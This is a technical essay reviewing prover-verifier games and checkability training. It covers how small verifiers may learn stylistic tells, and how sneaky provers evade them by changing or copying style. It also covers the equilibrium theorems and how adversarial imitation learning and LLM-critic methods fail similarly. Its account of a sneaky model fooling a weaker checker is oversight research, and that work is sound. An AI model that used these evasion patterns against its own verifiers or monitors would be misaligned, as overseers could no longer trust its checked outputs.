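A verifier that relies on a tell would allow this, because it has learned from earlier rounds which styles go with wrong answers. A new sneaky prover can get past it by avoiding those styles, without having to write like the helpful prover. Its new style then becomes a tell in the next verifier's training data, and the next sneaky prover can change style again. The generator in the toy GAN experiment behaved similarly, moving to another cluster whenever the discriminator caught up. Repeated style changes would explain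 how a tell can persist even though copying the helpful style would also fool the verifier, but this is a conjecture. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well a classifier could separate the roles at each point in training, which doesn't show whether the sneaky style changed between rounds.

The human evaluation also left out solutions from the CGC run because its training dynamics were worse. There is evidence that CGC produced less robust verifiers, but nobody knows whether its helpful solutions were harder for people to check.

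### Does separation stop the verifier from learning?

Kirchner and colleagues hypothesise that once a very small model can learn to separate the provers completely, their solutions no longer help to make the verifier more robust. The two runs fit this hypothesis, since the verifier improved steadily under SRC, where the provers became hard to separate, but not under CGC, where they stayed separable.

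But the comparison favoured SRC. The verifier's training data mix solutions from several earlier rounds, and the share from each round was the main setting that the researchers tuned. They chose shares that made robustness increase from round to round for SRC, then used the same shares for CGC, which failed on that measure. They acknowledge that CGC might have done better with its own settings or with more rounds.

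SRC also centres the scores within a batch and gives a flat −1 to everything at or below the average, while CGC does neither. No run used one of these features without the other, so we can't say which matters. In the batch of three, the best and worst rewards are also further apart under CGC (2.5) than under SRC (1.33). The penalty that keeps the prover close to its starting point had the same small weight in all the experiments, so it would have counted for less under CGC unless the training algorithm rescaled the rewards. The two roles could then have drifted further from their common starting point and from each other.

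The causation may also run the other way. According to OpenAI, each verifier learns to reject the previous prover's tricks. When a verifier rejects every odd style it has seen, a sneaky prover may have to write like the helpful one. Separability would then fall because the verifier had become robust. If the verifier failed to improve for some unrelated reason, the provers' styles could stay distinct.

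The early SRC rounds are the best evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. By the end of the first round, the AUC was close to 1, so the two provers were almost completely separable. The verifiers still became harder to fool over the following rounds, and only the training data change from one verifier to the next. Solutions from well-separated provers must therefore have helped the verifier, unless the new solutions came mostly from before the provers separated. The CGC run is also evidence against the strong version, since the number of steps eventually rose, starting in round 5, while the provers were still highly separable.

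A weaker version of the hypothesis fits the evidence better. Solutions from separated provers may teach the verifier mainly to recognise the sneaky style, and whether this helps depends on what the next sneaky prover does. If it writes more like the helpful prover, the next verifier can rely less on style and gains more from checking the maths. If it moves to a different recognisable style, the verifier learns to recognise that one instead. SRC may encourage the first response, because an incorrect solution has to outscore the average of a batch that may contain many correct ones, whereas CGC allows the second. On this view, separation is fairly harmless in the first round but does damage when it persists.

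No experiment has tested either version by varying separability alone. Such an experiment would make two copies of one set of solutions, with the same errors in both, but give the roles different styles in one copy and a shared style in the other, then train a separate verifier on each. The two runs show that changing the formula, along with everything it affects, can change how separable the provers are, but they don't show that separability held the verifier back. Kirchner and colleagues recommend only that anyone designing such a game pay attention to whether it encourages the provers to separate early. That is sensible even if their hypothesis is wrong, because high separability means the verifier could rely on style, whether or not it does.

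### Signs of separation in later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the separability measurement since 2024. The closest later experiment is by Kim and Lee, who reproduced the original training with two small open models, Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. To speed up training, they rescaled the verifier's scores to a standard spread and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it could avoid it. They stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover failed to reach the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data. This looks like the end of a successful SRC run, in which the sneaky prover can no longer find errors that convince the verifier. But they did not train discriminators or compare their reward with CGC, so their run can't confirm that a robust verifier coincides with hard-to-separate provers.

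Kim and Lee also trained a variant of the game in which one model solves the problem and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it must argue for a wrong one. Kim and Lee modelled the reward on SRC but removed the remaining incentive to write garbled errors. A sneaky solution earns −2 if its answer is correct, or if its answer is wrong and its score is no higher than the batch average. A wrong solution that scores above the average earns its centred score divided by the spread of the batch. In the batch of three, the correct and the garbled solution would both earn −2 and the polished error about 0.15, so the prover would gain nothing by moving from correct to garbled. In the batch of ten, however, all the solutions would earn −2, so the prover would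 learn nothing from the batch about which of them to prefer.

Kim and Lee's published samples show that a tell can also come from the prompt, before any reward has had an effect. Kirchner and colleagues only added a paragraph for the sneaky role, but Kim and Lee wrote two different prompts, one for a helpful maths tutor and one for a "sneaky" agent playing a game against a verifier. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, which makes 168 in total. The untrained sneaky translator begins by announcing a solution "that leads to a different answer" and ends by predicting that the verifier will be convinced, so a verifier can reject the solution without checking the arithmetic.

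After eight rounds of training, these remarks are gone and the two translators' solutions are much more alike. Both correctly calculate that 3 × 42 = 126 books went out today. The faithful translator then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, although the solver's own solution included it. The sneaky translator gives the wrong answer, "126 books", which follows from the written steps better than 168 does. A verifier could still rank the pair correctly by adding 42 to 126 itself, or by noticing that only the sneaky text has a "Solution" heading and a unit after its final number. One pair of samples can't show whether these differences recur, but Kim and Lee have released their code, so anyone could test this by generating more solutions and training a small discriminator on them.

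## Why the equilibrium theorems do not rule the failure out

If a verifier relies on style, the sneaky prover gains by copying the helpful prover's style, after which style should no longer distinguish the two. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their game, a verifier that accepts even one wrong solution can't be part of a stable outcome. But the theorem covers only stable outcomes, and training can stop somewhere else or never settle.

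### The theorem and its proof

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will answer with its best reply. In the theorem, the verifier leads and the prover, in both its roles, follows.

Kirchner and colleagues assume that the verifier's loss is zero only when it scores correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. They also assume that the prover gets more reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher score brings more reward. Finally, they assume that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that the prover can implement any mapping from problems to solutions. Under these assumptions, the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete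 and sound outcomes.

A complete and sound outcome is stable. The helpful prover already earns the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover scores 0 with every incorrect solution and would earn even less with a correct one. The verifier's loss is zero, so it cannot improve either.

For the converse, suppose the players are in equilibrium. The verifier could have committed to scoring every solution correctly, which would have given it zero loss whatever the prover did, so its equilibrium loss must be zero. The helpful prover must be right on every problem, because otherwise it would gain by switching to a correct solution. Completeness follows because the verifier must score those solutions 1 to have zero loss.

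Suppose that an incorrect solution to some problem would score above 0. Since the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it actually receives, the sneaky prover must be answering this problem with either a correct solution or an incorrect one that scores 0. Either way, it would earn more by switching to the incorrect solution that scores above 0. So it isn't playing its best reply, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Only this last step excludes tells, and it depends on the sneaky prover finding the solution that the verifier would wrongly accept.

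The order of play here is between the verifier and the prover. The theorem sets no order between the prover's helpful and sneaky roles, because the verifier scores each solution separately and neither role's reward depends on what the other writes. One proposed remedy changes the game by letting the sneaky prover write second, after seeing the helpful solution.

### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues had already shown that the order in which the verifier and prover choose their strategies matters a great deal. In their game, one prover always argues for "yes". They varied the order of choice and when the players learn which problem they face. For each of the eight combinations, they asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

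| Order of events | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both players at once, problem | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
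| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, both players at once | no | no | trivial verifier |

A trivial verifier chooses its strategy after receiving the problem. If the answer is "yes", it can choose to always answer "yes". This strategy requires no help from the prover and is useless for the next problem.

When the prover has to commit to a policy first, its best policy is to reveal nothing, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone" after a media strategy of drowning the truth in disinformation. In the game, the prover sees a bit, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier answers "1". If the prover commits to sending the bit's true value, the verifier will answer "0" with certainty half the time, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends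 the same ambiguous symbol instead, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is just log 2.

The coordination problem arises when both players choose at the same time. They can get stuck with the verifier ignoring all messages and the prover sending no proofs, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

In checkability training, the researchers fitted the verifier to solutions from earlier provers, then froze it while the next prover trained against it. The verifier therefore responds to earlier provers, although freezing it makes it look like the first mover in the game. If these alternating responses converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues also trained for Nash equilibria, because Stackelberg equilibria often take too much computation to find.

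The difference does not matter in Kirchner and colleagues' idealised game. In any Nash equilibrium of that game, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions and the sneaky prover only incorrect ones, because each prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role. The two solutions to a problem are then different texts, so a verifier that can give any score to any text will give the correct one a 1 and the incorrect one a 0. From here, the last step of the proof applies as before. A verifier that accepts wrong solutions because of their style is therefore not in either kind of equilibrium, but it remains unclear whether training reaches an equilibrium at all.

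### A game with two styles

A toy game shows how a verifier can do perfectly in training without being in equilibrium. Solutions come in two styles, A and B, and each is either correct or wrong. So far the helpful prover has written only correct solutions in A, and the sneaky prover only wrong solutions in B. Four rules fit these data without a single mistake:

| Rule | Correct, in A (in the data) | Wrong, in B (in the data) | Wrong, in A (not in the data) | Correct, in B (not in the data) |
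|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Accept correct | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Accept only correct solutions in A | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Reject only wrong solutions in B | accept | reject | accept | accept |

"Accept A" and "accept correct" both have zero loss on the data. The sneaky prover's best reply to "accept A" is a wrong solution in A, which scores 1, so the verifier misjudges every sneaky solution, which is half of its inputs. Against "accept correct", every wrong solution scores 0 and the sneaky prover has no better reply. A verifier that allowed for these replies before committing would never choose "accept A".

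If the verifier accepts only correct solutions in A, the sneaky prover again cannot get a wrong solution accepted, so this rule is also part of an equilibrium, even though it rejects correct solutions in B. Completeness, as Kirchner and colleagues define it, only requires the verifier to accept what one particular helpful prover writes. The theorem therefore allows a verifier that checks the maths but still rejects correct solutions in unfamiliar styles. It excludes reliance on style only when this leads the verifier to accept wrong solutions.

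### Where training departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes that provers can produce any mapping from problems to solutions. A language model can produce only some of these mappings, and its output is partly random. If the sneaky prover in the toy game could write only in B, the rule "accept A" would be stable. It would even count as sound, as long as the helpful prover never made a mistake in A.

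In checkability training, this premise is probably the least problematic. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with the same weights, so if it can write in A under one prompt, it very likely can under the other. Getting it to do so is harder.

That difficulty concerns the second premise, that the prover always finds its exact best reply. Reinforcement learning tries variations on what the model already writes and makes the better ones more common. If the verifier scores every solution in B at 0, small changes to a solution in B don't change its reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. The sneaky prover discovers the reward for wrong solutions in A only if it happens to write one. Otherwise it stays in B, and "accept A" survives as a local equilibrium, where no player gains by a small change although a large one would increase its reward. Kirchner and colleagues claim only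 that their own method can find an approximate local equilibrium, and they say that with neural networks nobody can guarantee finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently.

They also ended each round well before the prover had found a best reply. In some runs, they stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones, and in others they stopped after 4,000 or 8,000 steps. They saw no qualitative difference between the two stopping rules, but neither rule shows that no other wrong solution would score higher.

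Anil and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent reaches the right protocol in the bit game, but their assumptions make copying easy. They assume the prover starts with some chance of sending every permitted message, whereas a language model may be so unlikely to write a wrong solution in A that it never does so in training. Their proof also treats all the ambiguous symbols as one, on the grounds that they are interchangeable. This leaves out a prover that sends "5" when the bit is 1 and "9" when it is 0, which is the simplest tell the game allows. Their experiment with 16 symbols reached the right protocol, so such tells evidently don't last there. But the prover can remove one just by switching from "9" to "5", which is much easier than learning to write wrong solutions in another style.

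The third premise is that the verifier moves first and anticipates the prover's reply when choosing its rule. That is how it would decide between "accept A" and "accept correct". In checkability training, the verifier has only past solutions to learn from, and the two rules score equally well on the toy game's data.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) explain in *Neural Interactive Proofs* why anticipating the prover's response takes so much computation. Each update to the verifier's weights would have to account for how the change alters the prover's best reply. Calculating this involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is infeasible for a large model. Some approximations need less computation, but one of the best known may fail to converge.

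The method that does have a guarantee, though only of reaching a local equilibrium, also needs the verifier to learn much more slowly than the prover, so that the prover stays close to its best reply. Anil and colleagues' convergence proof instead assumes that the verifier learns much faster, and in the bit experiment they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. A fast verifier adapts to what the prover is doing now, which helps training reach a Nash equilibrium in a simple game but does not prepare the verifier for what the prover will do next.

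In the idealised game, a verifier that only reacts, without foresight, still ends up complete and sound if the players reach an equilibrium. But without foresight, there is no guarantee that they will reach one.

Finally, the proof assumes that the verifier could score every solution correctly, but a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute may be unable to do so. If the verifier in the toy game can see only style, both provers will write in whichever style it scores higher, and half of those solutions will be wrong. The best it can do is give that style a score of one half, which amounts to guessing. So even with perfect foresight and perfect replies, the only stable outcome is neither complete nor sound. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the poor results with their smallest verifier, which may have been unable to check solutions at all.

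### Why the easier rule can win

A verifier that can check correctness may still not learn to do so if style predicts the verdict and is easier to learn. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but the arithmetic of training makes it plausible.

When a verifier is trained with the logarithmic loss, each example's gradient with respect to the verifier's score has magnitude $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the verifier assigns to the right verdict. Anil and colleagues derive this formula to show that learning stops once a player achieves its objective. At the start, $p$ and the gradient magnitude are both about 0.5. Suppose the verifier then learns to recognise the two styles, and this alone raises $p$ to 0.99. The gradient magnitude falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was. Any skill the verifier hasn't yet learned, such as multiplying 5 by 9, must then be learned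 from this smaller gradient.

The verifier is likely to learn to recognise style before it learns to check correctness, because style looks the same from one problem to the next. If every sneaky solution opens its lines with "So", thousands of examples push the same weights in the same direction. The errors in those solutions vary. One solution may multiply incorrectly while another misreads the question, and each error calls for a different check. The verifier also has to work out the right value before it can notice the wrong one.

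The comparison between two zero-loss rules somewhat overstates the danger, because real tells are imperfect. On the helpful prover's mistakes and the untrained prover's solutions, $p$ stays low and the push stays strong. Experiments would have to show whether there are enough such examples to teach a small verifier to check correctness.

### Three rounds with two different endings

If the sneaky prover in the toy game does find ways to score, the outcome depends on which ones it finds. Both versions below start from the same data, with correct solutions in A and wrong ones in B, and in both the helpful prover stays in A.

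| Round | Copying: verifier's rule | Copying: sneaky prover's reply | Chasing: verifier's rule | Chasing: sneaky prover's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept A | wrong, in A | reject B | wrong, in C |
| 2 | accept correct | none that scores | reject B and C | wrong, in D |
| 3 | accept correct | none that scores | reject B, C and D | wrong, in E |

In the copying version, the sneaky prover deceives the first verifier completely. But the data for round 2 then contain correct and wrong solutions in the same style, which no rule based on style alone can separate. On these solutions the push to learn returns to one half. If the verifier is able to check correctness, training now pushes it to learn how, and by round 3 the game has settled into a complete and sound equilibrium.

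In every round of the chasing version, the verifier has zero loss on its training data, then accepts the next sneaky prover's wrong solutions. It learns to reject more styles but never has to check the maths, because correct and wrong solutions never share a style.

The two versions first differ in round 1, when the sneaky prover must copy style A if the verifier accepts only A, but can use any style except B if the verifier rejects only B. Both rules fit the toy data equally well. The real training data favour rules like the second, because they include correct solutions from the untrained prover in whatever styles it uses, and a verifier that accepted only the helpful prover's style would wrongly reject those in other styles. The helpful prover also starts afresh each round and may settle on a different style, which would give the verifier more styles to accept.

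The chase must end if the number of styles is finite and the verifier remembers them all, because once the verifier has ruled out every style except A, the sneaky prover has to copy A. But there are far more written styles than training rounds. The verifier's memory is also limited, since new solutions displace old ones in its training data. If solutions in B become rare enough in that data, the verifier may stop penalising B, and a later sneaky prover can return to it.

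The view that separation corrects itself is thus partly right. A tell rewards the sneaky prover for copying the helpful style, and a convincing copy removes the tell. This may be why separability fell under SRC, though it stayed high under CGC. Self-correction works when copying the helpful style is the easiest way for the sneaky prover to raise its score, and when the verifier can learn to check correctness once the tell has gone. If the sneaky prover can find a new style more easily than it can produce a convincing copy, the tell keeps changing form. If the verifier can't learn to check correctness, it has to guess once the tell disappears.

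Timing also matters, because even in the copying version, someone who stopped after fitting the first verifier would have a verifier with perfect training accuracy and no ability to find a mistake. Anil and colleagues warn more generally that models from such a game may behave unexpectedly if people deploy them before the game reaches equilibrium.

### What longer exchanges and worst-case losses change

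Hammond and Adam-Day find limits in the original protocol that would remain even if training worked perfectly. Anil and colleagues' theorem covers protocols in which the verifier never accepts a false claim. Such protocols can handle only problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A verifier that tolerates a small chance of error and can question the prover over several rounds can handle the much larger class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This limit matters little for school maths, because a written solution is already a proof that can be checked quickly.

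A second limit is more relevant to tells. Hammond and Adam-Day claim that the theorem fails in both directions once the original protocol allows some error, so that a valid proof system need not be a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, and such an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system. Their printed counterexample for the second claim contains a slip, because the prover could do better with a different strategy. The reason they give is still a good one. The players minimise an average loss over all problems, so the verifier can sacrifice rare problems to do well on common ones.

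Suppose one rule is right on 99% of problems and guesses on the other 1%, while a second rule errs at random 10% of the time on every problem. The first rule has the lower average loss, so a verifier that leads will choose it. But only the second makes a valid proof system, because the verifier can make errors rare on every problem by running it repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. Repeating the first rule doesn't help on the problems where it guesses.

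An average can hide a tell in the same way. The verifier in the earlier example was right 92.5% of the time but missed every error the helpful prover made.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore propose a protocol called nip, which replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst problem and lets the verifier and prover exchange several messages. They prove that its valid proof systems are exactly its approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria. In a variant, mnip, the verifier cross-examines two provers that can't communicate with each other. Since nobody can compute the worst case over all problems, they suggest either training on the average and hoping that the problems are regular enough, or adding an adversary that looks for problems on which the verifier fails.

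Letting the verifier ask questions can help it considerably. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points and lines) have the same structure. Under nip it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, while under the original protocol it did no better than with a prover that sent random messages. Hammond and Adam-Day point out a simple method for this task, in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. A verifier that can't send messages can't use this method. Unpredictable questions should also make a prover's fixed phrasing habits less useful as a guide to the verdict, though Hammond and Adam-Day did not test for tells.

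Hammond and Adam-Day's theorems are still about equilibria, and their experiments don't use the training methods designed to find them. In a second task, GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a program met its specification. With nip and mnip, the verifier's accuracy was about 11% higher than when it worked alone. In each of eight rounds, they retrained both models from scratch on the exchanges from all earlier rounds in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Like the verifier in checkability training, theirs learned from what provers had already done and could not anticipate their next reply.

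## Similar failures in imitation learning and in recent training of language-model judges

Other methods besides checkability training also teach a model to judge quality from examples by two authors, one better than the other. Robotics researchers used one years earlier, and one of their experiments shows more directly than anything in the prover-verifier literature that a judge can learn to recognise the author instead of judging quality. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models in similar ways, but the evidence for this failure in their work is mostly indirect.

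### A discriminator that memorised where the blocks were

In adversarial imitation learning, a robot learns a task from demonstrations, so nobody has to write a reward formula. A discriminator learns to distinguish camera images of an expert's demonstrations from images of the learner's attempts, and its score serves as the learner's reward. The standard method is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016.

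Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a version with a simple reward. If $D(s)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image $s$ comes from the expert, the learner earns

$$
R(s) = -\log\big(1 - D(s)\big).
$$

The reward is 0.69 for an image that the discriminator can't classify ($D(s) = 0.5$), but only 0.01 for one that it confidently attributes to the learner ($D(s) = 0.01$).

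The method assumes that looking like the expert means doing the task well. But the training labels record only who produced each image, so the discriminator can use any difference between the expert's images and the learner's. At first, the learner's clumsy movements are enough to distinguish them. As its movements become more like the expert's, the discriminator has to rely more on differences unrelated to the task. If it finds a reliable one, good and bad attempts alike earn almost no reward, and the learner's performance gets worse.

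The prover-verifier game can correct itself because once a sneaky prover copies the helpful style, only correctness distinguishes its solutions from the helpful prover's. In imitation learning, by contrast, only irrelevant differences tend to remain once the learner has acquired the expert's skill, and the discriminator still has to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Unlike a prover, which controls every word it writes, the learner can't always remove these differences, because some of them, such as the lighting or the objects' starting positions, are outside its control.

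Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red cube. It scored a point for every time step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode, but the researchers used these points only for evaluation. When they added a blue and a green block that had no part in the task, the score of their already improved version of GAIL fell from about 165 to about 30.

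The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy, and Żołna and colleagues concluded that it had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. Two tests support this. In the first, they started the learner's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer distinguished the learner from the experts. The learner then did much better, even though they still evaluated it on fresh positions. In the second, they showed the discriminator 25 new demonstrations. Its scores approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified the new human demonstrations as the learner's.

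The second test shows only that the discriminator had memorised something about particular demonstrations. The first shows what it had memorised, because changing the positions changed the result. Together, the tests measure the discriminator's reliance on an irrelevant feature. Nobody has yet measured this for a verifier in checkability training.

Another experiment shows how little a learner gains from a judge of this kind. Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every learner image a reward of 0. The learner could still learn something because its memory held the demonstrations and their rewards. On the plain lifting task, it reached about half the score of the researchers' best method. With the extra blocks, it averaged less than 5 points out of 200.

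Two of the three conditions for a tell clearly hold here. The expert is better than the learner, at least early in training, and the block positions identify the expert. The third condition, ease of learning, matters less here than it does for a verifier. Memorising 100 arrangements of blocks isn't obviously easier than recognising a lifted cube, but once the learner can also lift the cube, only the arrangements still help the discriminator distinguish it from the expert.

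### Penalising the discriminator for irrelevant differences

General methods for preventing overfitting don't solve this problem. The discriminator needs the red cube's position, so it can't ignore positions altogether. Żołna and colleagues add that irrelevant features are often easier to learn than relevant ones, in which case limiting the discriminator could make it rely on them more. A tiny discriminator on top of a fixed, random image-processing network coped better with the extra blocks, but it still scored well below their remedy.

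That remedy, called TRAIL, uses two constraining sets, one of expert images and one of learner images, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The images come from the first ten frames of each episode, before either the expert or the learner has done any of the task. If the discriminator can tell the expert's frames from the learner's, it must be using something other than skill.

Let $G$ be the usual GAIL objective, which is higher the more probability the discriminator assigns to the right author. With expert images $s_E$ and learner images $s_A$, and with hats for images from the constraining sets, the discriminator maximises

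$$
L = G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A).
$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the discriminator for recognising the author in ordinary images. The second term penalises it for doing so in the early frames, and switches off when accuracy there falls below one half. Without this cutoff, the discriminator could increase its objective by predicting the wrong author in those frames, which would still require it to recognise the right one.

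Żołna and colleagues also stopped the learner's training episodes soon after the discriminator's score suggested success. This kept images of a finished task more common in the demonstrations than in the learner's episodes, so the discriminator could still use success to recognise the expert. They used the same early stopping for the improved GAIL, so it differs from TRAIL only in having no constraining sets. The table shows the best average score in the first 12 hours of training, with and without random image distortions such as changes in brightness, cropping and added noise.

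| Task | Images distorted in training? | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift the cube | no | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lift the cube, with two extra blocks | yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Lift the cube, with two extra blocks | no | about 5 | about 10 |

The constraining sets help most when there are extra blocks to memorise, but even then only when combined with distortions. Without distortions, the discriminator probably overfits in ways that don't show up in the early frames.

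TRAIL also withstood a change in the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and the learner's attempts, while the same change reduced the score of GAIL with early stopping. On four tasks without deliberately added distractions, including stacking and inserting blocks, TRAIL performed as well as the human demonstrators. Plain GAIL failed, and GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on all four.

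The remedy requires someone to know which parts of the data can't reveal skill. In robotics, the first few frames are an easy choice. Any number from 1 to 20 worked well, and performance gradually declined with more. Images of an arm moving at random in both settings worked about as well. For written solutions, the nearest counterpart might be the opening lines that restate the problem. But those lines can already contain the error, as when a sneaky solution misreads the question, so a verifier that learned to ignore them would miss some mistakes.

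*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) proposes a penalty that doesn't require anyone to pick out irrelevant images. It illustrates the idea with a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, and so fails when the backgrounds change. If the training data come from several settings, a cue that works in only some of them is probably not a property of the animal.

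Their penalty, which they took from a method called invariant risk minimisation, tests whether the discriminator is well adjusted in each setting. For a setting $e$ with loss $L_e$, the discriminator minimises

$$
L_e(D) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w L_e(w \cdot D)\,\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2 ,
$$

where $w$ multiplies the discriminator's output and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the loss in some setting would fall when all outputs were slightly larger or smaller, the gradient isn't zero and the discriminator pays for it. A discriminator that relies on a cue from one setting will be overconfident in another where the cue fails, so it can't easily avoid the penalty in both.

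Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty on four simulated walking robots, with two imitation methods and two reinforcement learning algorithms. The average reward was higher with the penalty in all 16 comparisons. In the best-known combination, a four-legged robot trained with GAIL, it rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. But the results varied widely, with spreads of 1,835 and 1,243 around those two averages.

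On a simpler task, in which a point moves across a plane to a target, Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested four strengths of the penalty in eight configurations. In their published averages, the penalised version did better than the unpenalised one in 16 of the 32 comparisons, which doesn't support their description of the effect as consistently positive.

They use a model of how the training data arise to infer that the discriminator relies on irrelevant features, but they don't measure that reliance. The demonstrations came from several settings, so irrelevant features could have identified the expert, but no experiment shows that the discriminator used them. The penalty might help the walking robots only by making the discriminator less confident, since overconfident discriminators are a common problem in adversarial training whatever features they use. This work therefore adds a possible remedy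 but little evidence that the failure occurred.

### Critics that compare a model's answer with an expert's

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied a similar method to language models, to train them to reason on tasks that have many expert answers but no automatic way to check new ones. In this method, called RARO, a single Qwen2.5 model both answers questions and acts as the critic. The critic sees a question with an expert's answer and the model's answer in random order, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The answering model gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

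The first condition for a tell holds, because the expert answers are right far more often than the model's. A critic that recognised the expert by format alone would get the full reward every time. The answering model would then learn to copy the format and might never learn any maths.

This doesn't seem to have happened on the maths tasks. On Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 2.0% to 54.4%. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers reached 57.7%, and fine-tuning on the expert answers reached 40.7%. On DeepMath, a broad collection of maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 44.2% to 57.5%, compared with 66.2% with a checking program.

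Several details suggest that the critic had no easy stylistic cue on these tasks. The models reason before they answer, but the critic compares only the answers, and an answer such as "$y = x$" leaves little room for style. When Cai and colleagues made the critic give its verdict without reasoning first, it ended up declaring every pair a tie, although recognising a format should not have required reasoning.

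With reasoning, the critic still declared a tie in about 70% of pairs. A tie is the best choice only if the critic's chance of picking the expert correctly is below 55%. Some ties are unavoidable, because the two answers are the same when the small model is right. But the small model was right on only about 41% of test problems, so the critic must also have declared many ties where the small model was wrong. If some feature had reliably identified the expert's answer, the critic could have received more reward on those pairs by picking the expert.

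The best evidence that the critic learned more than how to recognise the expert comes from using it after training. Cai and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and let the critic choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. The same model wrote all the answers in a tournament, so recognising the expert can't explain the gain. The critic may still have used clues other than correctness, but whatever it used helped it find right answers.

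The method was less stable on poetry, where the critic compares whole poems and has far more stylistic cues to use. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest model's poems beat the human ones in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 1.2%. However, the rewards of both the critic and the answering model swung up and down during training, which Cai and colleagues compare to discriminators overfitting to passing quirks of a generator. The critic could plausibly have learned a stylistic tell here, but swinging rewards are common in adversarial training, and Cai and colleagues did not measure what the critic responded to.

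Another instability seems closer to the case of a sneaky prover that keeps changing style. Half of the critic's training pairs normally come from a store of all the answering model's past answers. Without this store, the answering model cycled through patterns that temporarily fooled the critic, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath dropped from 41.3% to 35.4%. The critic evidently lost the ability to detect earlier patterns, which supports keeping past solutions in a verifier's training data. But Cai and colleagues don't report whether the patterns were stylistic, and fooling the critic is reward hacking either way, so this instability isn't evidence that the critic had learned a tell.

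*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a single model write all the solutions to a problem, so there is no second author whose style a judge could learn to recognise. The model then compares its solutions in pairs and rates each from 1 to 10. When a model rates its solutions one at a time, it often gives high scores to plausible wrong ones. Comparing them in pairs improved the accuracy of the final choice by up to 10%. Singh and colleagues also train one model to write and compare solutions at the same time, so that it learns to compare the kind of solutions it currently writes.

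The first condition fails here because every solution comes from the same model doing the same job, so authorship can't predict correctness. Other cues, such as hedged wording, could still predict it. The gains show that the comparisons select better solutions, but not whether the model checks the steps.

### A discriminator rewarded for both source and correctness

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) train a reasoning model together with a smaller discriminator (7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters in the main experiment). The discriminator judges whether each slice of a solution, up to about 320 tokens (words or parts of words), is sound. The reasoner earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, plus the share of its slices that the discriminator approves.

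The discriminator receives two rewards. The first is for verdicts on the slices that agree with whether the final answer was correct. The second, which has twice the weight, is for distinguishing the reasoner's slices from slices of reference solutions, regardless of errors. The rewards conflict when the reasoner writes a sound slice on the way to a correct answer, because the first favours a "yes" and the second favours a "no".

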